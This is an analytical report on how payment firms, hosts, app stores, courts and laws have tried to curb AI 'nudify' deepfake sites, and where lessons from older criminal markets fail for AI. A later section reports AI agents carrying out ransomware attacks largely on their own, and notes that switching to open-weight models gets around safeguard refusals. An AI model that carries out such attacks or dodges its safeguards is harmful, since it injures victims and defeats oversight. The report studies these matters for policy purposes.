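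Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly defenders install fixes. Suppose a new closed model can exploit a flaw in software used by 1,000 hospitals, and each month a tenth of the hospitals still exposed install the fix. If open models gain the same ability after four months, 656 hospitals will still be exposed, compared with 349 if it takes ten months.

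## What happened when sites that make fake nude images lost payments, hosting and app stores?

"Nudify" services use AI to turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. Many run on public image models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, which nobody can take back. But the services sell openly to people who couldn't set up such a model themselves, so they need websites, payments and ways for customers to find them. This makes them a useful test of what the suppliers of those inputs can achieve when the model can't be withdrawn. Since 2024, prosecutors, technology companies and payment firms have acted to cut off several of these inputs.

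### Who supplies the sites

In July 2025, Lakatos published an analysis of 85 nudify sites in Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through companies such as PayPal and Coinbase, either directly or through an intermediary. Lakatos estimated the trade's revenue at up to $36 million a year, but he used outside data because he didn't have the sites' own accounts.

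*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a larger count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found 181 sites in March 2026. Cloudflare protected or delivered 58% of them, Vercel hosted 16%, and Namecheap had registered 36% of the domains. ISD argues that a few companies could disrupt much of the trade, but warns that operators can quickly move to other suppliers.

There are fewer operators than sites. ISD examined 28 sites closely and found shared icons, addresses and contact details, which suggested many groups of sites, each under common control. An operator who loses one domain may therefore already have another running.

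ISD found no sign that the suppliers knew what they were supporting. But ignorance can't fully explain their continued support, because Indicator had publicly named several of them. Months after the July analysis, Indicator found that six of ten leading sites still offered Google sign-in and five still used Cloudflare. Sites that publish the images depend on similar companies. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study by Morgan, Farid and Nightingale in which Cloudflare was the most common hosting provider.

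### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, interviewed Chiu, the city attorney, eighteen months after the lawsuit. Two defendants had settled, and Chiu expected to win by default against at least three others. His office was still trying to deliver the court papers to another. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

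In an earlier statement about ten of the sites, the San Francisco City Attorney described them as offline or no longer accessible in California. A site that only blocks Californians keeps its customers everywhere else, and neither statement gives the number of sites that closed completely.

Suppliers provided information that helped the case. Chiu told ABC7 News, in *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*, that his office had traced the first ten sites partly by contacting search and payment companies.

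### Meta and the advertiser of CrushAI

In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Thubron's *Meta sues maker of Crush AI nudify app* reports that more than 8,000 of the company's ads had appeared in two weeks. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) says Joy Timeline kept placing ads after Meta repeatedly removed them. Meta had also given other technology companies more than 3,800 addresses of nudify sites and apps.

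While preparing its article on the lawsuit, Indicator found 13 active ads for CrushAI and more than 100 for other nudify services. Later that year, it counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools since September 10. These counts don't show whether CrushAI advertised less, so the lawsuit may have worked against it.

Even a complete advertising ban would have little effect on the largest sites. In ISD's data, display ads brought 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites, and social media brought 3.6%. More than half of visits were direct, and a quarter came from search engines. Indicator found that Meta ads mostly promoted smaller services, while the largest relied on adult websites and repeat customers. Losing ads would therefore mainly hurt newcomers. Search engines could do more, but ISD still found links to nudify tools on the first page of results at Google, Bing and Yahoo.

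### App store removals

Apple and Google review apps before listing them, and both prohibit nudify apps. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a watchdog group, has repeatedly found such apps in their stores anyway. The table's January figures come from TTP's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. For April, the number of apps found comes from Android Authority (2026), and the removals come from International Business Times' *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

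| Month in 2026 | Found at Apple | Removed by Apple | Found at Google | Removed by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47 | 27 or 28 | 55 | 31 |
| April | 18 | 15 | 20 | 7 |

The lower count in April doesn't prove that the trade had shrunk, because TTP searched differently each time. In April it looked at how the stores themselves guided users, and it reported that their ads and search suggestions sometimes led people straight to the apps (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026).

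ISD made a more consistent comparison by searching both stores for the same terms in March and June. It found numerous apps in March and none in June, but this shows only that apps were no longer advertised as nudify tools. Park (2026) reports in *SF Attorney Orders Apple and Google to Pull AI Nudify Apps* that San Francisco sent the two companies legal demands in July over 13 more apps, which were often presented as face-swap or photo-editing tools.

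By November, researchers had found a more elaborate disguise. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarizes a WIRED investigation into more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as everyday tools, such as language tutors. After installation, an app contacted the operator's server, which controlled whether the user saw the harmless version or the explicit one. Users could apparently get the explicit version by arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms, so an app store employee who opened the app directly might never see it. Pharmacies that lied about their line of business used a cruder version of the same defense.

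Apple removed 19 of these apps, according to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* (2026). Meta says it banned the operator in 2025, but the ban evidently didn't keep the apps out of the stores.

Removing an app from a store also doesn't disable it for people who have already installed it. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (Tech Transparency Project, 2026) reports that removed apps still worked on the group's test phones. That October investigation found 135 apps with $3.9 billion in revenue, compared with $117 million for the apps found in January. The increase is a poor measure of growth because the apps include Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot (Sherman, 2026, *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*), and most of Grok's revenue presumably has nothing to do with nude images.

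### How nudify sites take cards

Many nudify sites display the names or logos of ordinary payment companies, but ISD didn't check whether those companies served them. When ISD followed the payment process on the 28 sites, it found that card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so the customer sees a familiar card checkout while the site receives cryptocurrency.

An intermediary that accepts cards weakens one of the main effects of losing card payments. The booter vDOS lost customers who wouldn't pay in Bitcoin, but a nudify site's customers don't have to use cryptocurrency. The intermediary becomes the new chokepoint, since it still needs someone to process its card payments.

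At least four of the 28 sites also accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Another site recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts and advertised earnings of $1,000–5,000 a month. The larger sites seem able to afford such arrangements. One claims to have paid affiliates over $2.6 million. Affiliates receive up to 40% of each sale, so this implies at least $6.5 million in sales through affiliates alone.

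### Civitai's dispute with payment companies

Civitai is a lawful website where people share image models. Many of these are adapters, small add-ons that let a public model produce a particular style or person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 adapters on Civitai that imitated real people, or 15% of the items surveyed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) explains that making an adapter takes little time, computing power or skill.

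Payment companies pushed Civitai to change in 2025:

1. Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped people from earning money from content that depicted real people and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.
2. Its card processor left anyway. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) says the processor withdrew a day early and without warning. Civitai promised cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week.
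3. Civitai then banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that it cited both payment pressure and new laws.
4. In October, Civitai (2025) relaunched a separate site for non-explicit content, which accepted credit cards.

A second model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under payment pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies had more influence over these model-sharing sites than over a typical nudify service because the model-sharing sites had lawful businesses to protect.

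Many of the banned models survived. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it deleted the models, and users organized an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about 15% of the 33,804 adapters in the earlier count. People may have kept many of the others on their own computers, but beginners would have more trouble finding those copies. Nobody seems to have measured whether the ban reduced the number of images people made.

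### The supplier that closed MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was a site for sharing fake sexual videos, with more than 650,000 users. It closed in May 2025 after an unnamed "critical service provider" permanently withdrew its service. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) notes that the site also blamed a loss of data, which may explain why, unlike many booters, it didn't reopen elsewhere.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied what happened on three other sites. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week before the closure, so the study treated the two events as one intervention. It compared each site's deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site that had closely followed the deepfake section before the intervention. The estimated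 effect is the gap between the two afterward.

The deepfake section of one site received 737 more posts a week than expected. A section for AI-generated images on another site received 103 more, and a request board on 4chan received 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that board, 86% began with a request for a fake sexual image.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mostly moved to other sites. But an earlier count found 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 134 a week if the count covered all seven years of the site. The increase on the first site alone was more than five times that rate, so former MrDeepfakes users probably don't account for all of it. Better AI tools could also explain the pattern, because they would have increased activity in the deepfake sections but not in the comparison sections. Activity on the first site also began to rise in March, before either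 event. The study is therefore good evidence that the closure didn't reduce activity on these sites, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase.

### What the newer laws require

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can report platforms that don't comply, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The Act covers publication, so a service that only makes an image and returns it to the customer may fall outside it.

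Enforcement has begun with websites that host the images. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. In June, the Justice Department seized domains that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*.

British law goes further and, since February 2026, has made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, criminalizes supplying nudify tools and sets a 48-hour deadline for removing reported images. ISD considered it too early to judge the Act's effect and noted that British online safety law doesn't give app stores the same duties as social media and search companies.

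Minnesota has banned nudification technology too, and xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick argues that the ban is too broad, partly because it also covers images made with consent. In September, a judge ruled against xAI, which had waited almost three months to sue, according to Masnick and Moody.

In November, three US senators asked technology companies about nudify apps in app stores and advertising, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026).

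### Did traffic fall?

The available counts don't follow the same sites over time. The first row of the table comes from the research company Graphika, whose count ISD cites.

| Count | Sites | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 | 24 million unique visitors |
| San Francisco, first half of 2024 | 16 | About 33 million visits |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
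| ISD, December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40 million unique visitors |
| ISD's ten busiest, December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | About 54 million visits |

The second, third and fifth rows are based on different lists of sites, so the apparent large fall from the second to the third and the apparent fivefold rise from the third to the fifth are misleading. ISD, for example, also included face-swap and image-editing sites.

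Indicator's own comparison is more useful. Traffic to the ten sites it covers rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, a period that included Meta's lawsuit and Civitai's ban. Visits to one leading site more than doubled from their earlier average, to 1.98 million. If that site was among the ten, the other nine together probably lost traffic, so customers may have moved between sites.

The steepest recorded decline involved Grok, which runs on xAI's servers. ISD found more than 428,000 posts on X from November 2025 through March 2026 that asked Grok to alter a woman's clothing or appearance. On January 9, xAI limited image generation to paying users, and five days later it added safeguards against undressing people. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Most of the 428,000 posts came before January 12, at the height of the news coverage, so some of the decline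 probably had causes other than xAI's restrictions. The safeguards may not have lasted, since Sherman still listed Grok as a nudify app in December.

Payment companies probably achieved more than any other outside supplier. Their pressure led Civitai to ban a whole category of models. MrDeepfakes closed when a supplier dropped it, but activity grew elsewhere. No supplier's refusal has produced a measured, lasting fall in traffic to the nudify sites themselves. Cloudflare had evidently not refused to serve these sites as a group by March 2026, so nobody knows how quickly they could replace it.

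## Where does the comparison with older criminal markets fail?

Nudify sites use new technology, but they need customers, websites and payments much as counterfeit pharmacies did. Other uses of AI may fit the older pattern less well. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps on its own, could do work that criminals now buy from each other. AI also makes it cheaper to rebuild a service that has been shut down. Reducing the number of attempts may not help much where a single success would be a disaster. AI companies also face weaker penalties than banks for keeping a criminal customer, and tougher penalties would make them turn away more customers who have done nothing wrong.

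### Will customers still need a seller?

Seizing a server or freezing an account does the most damage when many customers depend on one seller. If each customer could hand the whole job to an AI agent, police would have to pursue the customers one by one.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes a hypothetical extreme in which forum members buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box", software that does most of a gang's work and earns its owner a passive income. Somebody would still have to sell the software, but a buyer who could run it without the seller's servers could keep using it after a takedown.

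In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported on JadePuffer, which it billed as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had planned and carried out from start to finish. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no human directed the attack, but *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (CNN Indonesia, 2026) reports that hackers still took part in the preparation. *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the attack lost the data it had encrypted, so a victim who paid would presumably have got nothing back. A beginner with an agent also has no known brand to persuade victims to pay.

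In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack carried out partly by an AI agent and partly by a person at a keyboard. It was the first attack combining the two that his company, Bitdefender, had investigated.

Fraud has moved in the same direction. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 34 insiders from romance-baiting scams, in which workers spend a long time winning a victim's trust before taking money. All 34 mentioned using AI in their daily work, mostly by copying text to and from ChatGPT. Some gangs were testing software that let one worker chat with several victims at once. None of the insiders reported full automation of a scam, or even of its long trust-building stage. However, the interviews date from late 2024 and 2025, and the researchers expected full automation to follow as costs fell.

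A few sellers may already be losing work to AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes forum members who asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces as a person would. Others told them to use an AI company's own agent, and no market for such bots developed. Since January 2026, forum members have also complained that prices for software work are falling.

But criminals buy much more than code. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) explains that customers of the phishing kit Tycoon 2FA typically used other services to send bulk email, host websites and make money from stolen accounts. An AI agent could write the emails and build the fake login page, but its owner would still need servers, stolen data and a way to cash out. EvilTokens, reportedly built largely with AI coding tools, also relied on hosting providers and cloud services, according to Greig.

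Criminals also pay for convenience. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues give the example of Zeus, a program for stealing bank passwords that originally cost several thousand dollars a copy. When someone leaked its source code, Zeus became free and the market for copies collapsed. Sellers then began charging a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it for people who couldn't do it themselves.

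An AI agent might do that setup work today, so the Zeus example is weaker evidence than it was. The need for stolen data and cash-out services is harder to remove, because an agent can't produce either by writing code. If AI lets more people attempt crimes, they will compete more for infected computers, hosting and money launderers. Suppliers of those inputs could then become more important chokepoints, while code sellers lose business.

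### Does AI take the tedium out of running a service?

Collier and colleagues used the Zeus case to support a broader argument that dull work is a weak point of criminal services. They conducted eleven interviews with people involved in running booters and read posts from forums and chat channels. Much of the work resembled an ordinary office job. Staff answered customers' questions, moved servers when a host banned them and read abuse reports. Forum moderators often earned around $20 a month.

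The work brought little status, and many people got tired of it. One former booter operator, who had to scan for misconfigured machines and filter the results every few hours, said he "lost all motivation" after almost a year. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, burnout drives more people out of cybercrime than the justice system does.

Takedowns serve a purpose even when the service comes back, because each one creates more repetitive work for the administrators, and some of them may eventually quit. A few resignations can matter a lot, because competent server managers are scarce and many booters resell attacks from a few larger ones. One provider got 70% of his capacity from other sites.

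The interviews show that boredom makes people leave, but not how many takedowns it takes before they do. Some people also liked the work because it demanded so little. A service that runs itself would be even better for one provider, who said he could sit in his chair, smoke weed and still make money.

Collier and colleagues found that most groups hadn't automated the dull work because they lacked the technical skill. AI coding tools can now supply some of that skill. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* reports little discussion of AI agents on the forums, and most of it concerns administration, maintenance and bots.

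AI-written software also creates maintenance work. Since January 2026, forum members have complained much more often about projects that were quick to start but became hard to maintain, partly because their owners didn't understand the code. A booter operator who has an agent rebuild his website may spend more time looking for a fault in it than the agent saved him.

AI also does little to shorten some delays. If a pharmacy needs ten hours to rebuild its website and 14 days to open a bank account, a tool that cuts the ten hours to one still leaves it waiting 14 days for the account. The time savings matter most for domains and websites, but booter operators could already replace those quickly, so AI can save them little time.

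Defenders are automating their work too. Microsoft runs a program called Statutory Automated Disruption, which uses copyright law against the servers that control malware. Boscovich, the lawyer who leads the company's legal strategy against cybercrime, explains to Microsoft how it works:

1. Investigators take the malware apart and check whether it uses Microsoft's programming interfaces, the commands through which other software works with Microsoft's products.
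2. If the malware breaks the copyright terms for those interfaces, Microsoft sends a notice to the company hosting its control server. The notice relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that film companies use against pirated copies.
3. The hosting company removes the server, because it could face heavy penalties if it didn't.

Boscovich traces the idea to *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which he says US courts ruled that such interfaces are copyrightable. The Supreme Court only assumed this for the sake of argument and decided for Google on other grounds, so the legal basis is less certain than he suggests. But a hosting company has little reason to go to court for a customer who controls malware.

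Microsoft says the program lets it act repeatedly "without requiring formal litigation". It added the password stealer Lumma to the program to stop Lumma's operators from rebuilding it, according to the company's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. AI has also sped up the investigations. Microsoft says that in the case against Amadey and StealC, investigators asked an AI model about the malware in plain English and got answers in minutes instead of hours or days.

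If AI speeds up criminals and the people who remove their sites equally, the balance between them may not change. Suppose a criminal website stays up for ten days before its host removes it, and the operator needs ten hours to rebuild it. The site is online 96% of the time. If removal then takes one day and rebuilding takes one hour, the site is still online 96% of the time. AI helps the operator only if it speeds up rebuilding more than removal.

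Which side gains more may depend on where the servers are hosted. The DMCA doesn't apply outside the United States, so Microsoft can't use it to compel a foreign host. Microsoft shares its notices with foreign domain registries and security companies, but a bulletproof host in Russia can ignore them. Comparing how long Lumma's new servers stayed online before and after the program began covering Lumma, by country, would show how much the automation achieves.

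### What if one success is enough?

If police prevent 30% of booter attacks, they spare many people an outage. A 30% reduction is less reassuring when a single successful attack could cut power to a large region or start an epidemic.

If every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects the others:

> chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Preventing 30 of the attempts lowers that chance only to about 50%.

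| Situation | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 30% fewer attempts | 70 | 1% | 51% |
| 90% fewer attempts | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Each attempt half as likely to succeed | 100 | 0.5% | 39% |

The result also depends on whom the intervention stops. Suppose 90 of the 100 attempts come from amateurs, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and ten come from experts, each with a 10% chance. The chance of at least one success is 68%. Stopping 30 of the amateur attempts lowers that chance only to 67%. Closing a booter or removing a model from a popular website probably discourages mostly beginners, so it may barely reduce the chance of a rare disaster.

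AI can also increase the number of attempts. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that attackers could use GPT-4 to exploit known software flaws for a few dollars each and run many attempts in parallel. Computing costs have fallen a lot since then. If an intervention removes 30 of 100 attempts, the remaining attackers need to make only 43% more attempts each to restore the total.

Interventions can still be worthwhile. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, lowering its chance from 63% to 51% saves about $1.3 billion on average, far more than a typical takedown costs.

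The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of the same agent may all fail for the same reason, and a failed attack may alert the defenders, who can fix the flaw before the next attempt. In the table, fixing half of the exploitable flaws would do more than stopping 30% of the attackers, if that fix halves each attempt's chance of success.

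Seized customer records could also help police find the dangerous minority. Police who close a service and find 3,000 customers in its database can look for the few with unusual skills or targets. The records won't help if those few run an open-weight model on their own computers, because they won't be in any service's database.

### What does it cost to keep a criminal customer?

The more a merchant misbehaves, the more its acquiring bank risks in chargebacks and fines. AI companies face a growing number of legal duties, but these rarely make each criminal customer comparably costly to them.

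The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, much more than Visa's fines. But the Act punishes poor risk management, so a company with sound procedures could still miss thousands of phishing gangs without being fined.

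Victims may find it hard to recover their losses directly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to cover products put on sale after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal data caused by defects, but not for purely financial losses. Someone whose savings went to a scammer would therefore need another legal basis for a claim.

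EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out in 2014 that US federal law generally doesn't hold online services responsible for what their users do. That protection applies less clearly to an AI company, because its model writes the answer. A victim who sued for negligence would still have to show that the company's carelessness caused the loss, which is hard if the criminal could have used a competitor's model.

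California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, so it gives companies little reason to look for ordinary fraud.

Companies often act against abuse even without the threat of a fine. PayPal closed booters' accounts, and Anthropic gave up revenue to keep out distillers. A typical criminal subscriber also pays too little to justify risking a scandal. But finding that subscriber costs money, and a company that spends heavily on it may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. Voluntary effort is therefore least dependable when a company is short of money or the abuse attracts no publicity.

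Lawmakers could fine AI companies for every criminal they miss, but large fines would lead companies to close many honest customers' accounts. Suppose closing an honest customer's account costs the company $200 in lost revenue. If the fine for keeping a criminal is also $200, the company saves money by closing any account that is more likely than not to be criminal. If the fine is $20,000, it saves money by closing accounts with only a 1% chance of being criminal. Closing 100 such accounts would remove one criminal and 99 honest customers, who would bear much of the harm.

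### When honest customers lose service

Microsoft made a large mistake of this kind in June 2014, when it tried to stop two families of malware whose operators used No-IP, a company that gives home computers and other devices a fixed internet name even when their numerical addresses change. According to eWeek's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, Microsoft said 93% of the domains the botnets used were on No-IP. That concentration made No-IP an excellent chokepoint by the standards of the spam studies.

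Microsoft went to a federal court in Nevada without telling No-IP, and on June 26 the court let it take temporary control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft was supposed to block more than 18,400 names under those domains and let all other traffic through. Instead, nearly five million names stopped working.

No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) says that Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the usual billions of queries a day and that 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable. One customer commented on that page that he used No-IP for the cameras that let him check on his elderly mother. Microsoft blamed the outages on a technical error and expressed regret, according to The Register's *What's that burning tire smell?* (2014). Microsoft returned 22 of the domains on July 2 and the last one the next day.

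The operation did disrupt the malware, and with enough server capacity the damage might have been small. But No-IP argues that the operation was unnecessary, because an email to its abuse team would have got the criminal names removed. No-IP has an obvious interest in saying so, but its staff found that only a fraction of the names on Microsoft's list were active, which suggests that they had already removed many of them.

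Microsoft told the court that advance notice would let the botnets' operators escape. EFF accepts that this may have justified secrecy toward the operators, but not toward No-IP. Microsoft later agreed that No-IP had not been knowingly involved. Because the judge heard only one side, nobody in the courtroom could explain how many innocent people used the service or how much traffic it carried.

With automated copyright notices, the risk comes from many smaller mistakes. In a study summarized by WILMap, a Stanford project on the liability of online companies, about 4.2% of copyright removal requests targeted material that clearly didn't match the work in question, or roughly 4.5 million requests in six months. By another measure, 28.4% raised some question about their validity. Microsoft's error rate may be much lower, because over two-thirds of the copyright requests targeted file-sharing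 sites, while an investigator can usually test whether a server controls malware. But a hosting company that fears a large penalty has little reason to check whether a request is correct.

Security researchers face a similar problem with AI safeguards. Microsoft's investigators used an AI model to explain malicious code, and an independent researcher may need the same help. That request can resemble one from a criminal who wants to improve the code. If a safeguard refuses it, the researcher may lose only a few minutes, but those minutes could matter during an attack. Both the researcher and the criminal can avoid the refusal by switching to an open-weight model.

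Tiered access can help researchers who work for a recognized company. It does less for a student, a volunteer or someone in a country where the AI company doesn't verify users. They may also have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially if they investigate their own government's spyware.

Anonymity is central to the civil-liberties objection. In the No-IP case, Microsoft argued that a careful provider would collect every user's real name, address and telephone number and put them in a public database. EFF answered that the US Constitution protects anonymous speech and that providers had no such duty. It warned that Microsoft's theory would make nearly every free online service negligent.

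The objection is stronger for AI than for card payments. A bank learns what a customer bought, but an AI company may read questions about the customer's health, politics or legal troubles, and an identity check attaches the customer's name to them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* notes that chatbots also let police monitor what users do. It mentions this as a possible advantage against criminals, but the same access would expose all other users.

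The First Amendment restricts only governments, so a private company is largely free to demand identification or close an account. That freedom makes private gatekeepers useful to police. Civil-liberties groups distrust them for the same reason, because a government could get companies to enforce rules that it couldn't lawfully enforce itself, and the affected customers might never get a hearing.

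Independent review doesn't have to be slow, though supporters of private action argue that courts can't keep up with criminals who rebuild within hours. Microsoft says that in cases against government-backed hackers, it has asked courts to appoint a monitor who can hear its request by phone within 24 to 48 hours and approve the seizure of a new domain. A similar arrangement could give customers a quick way to challenge the closure of an AI account. A researcher who loses access to a model may have only a support form, unlike No-IP, which had lawyers and got its domains back within days.
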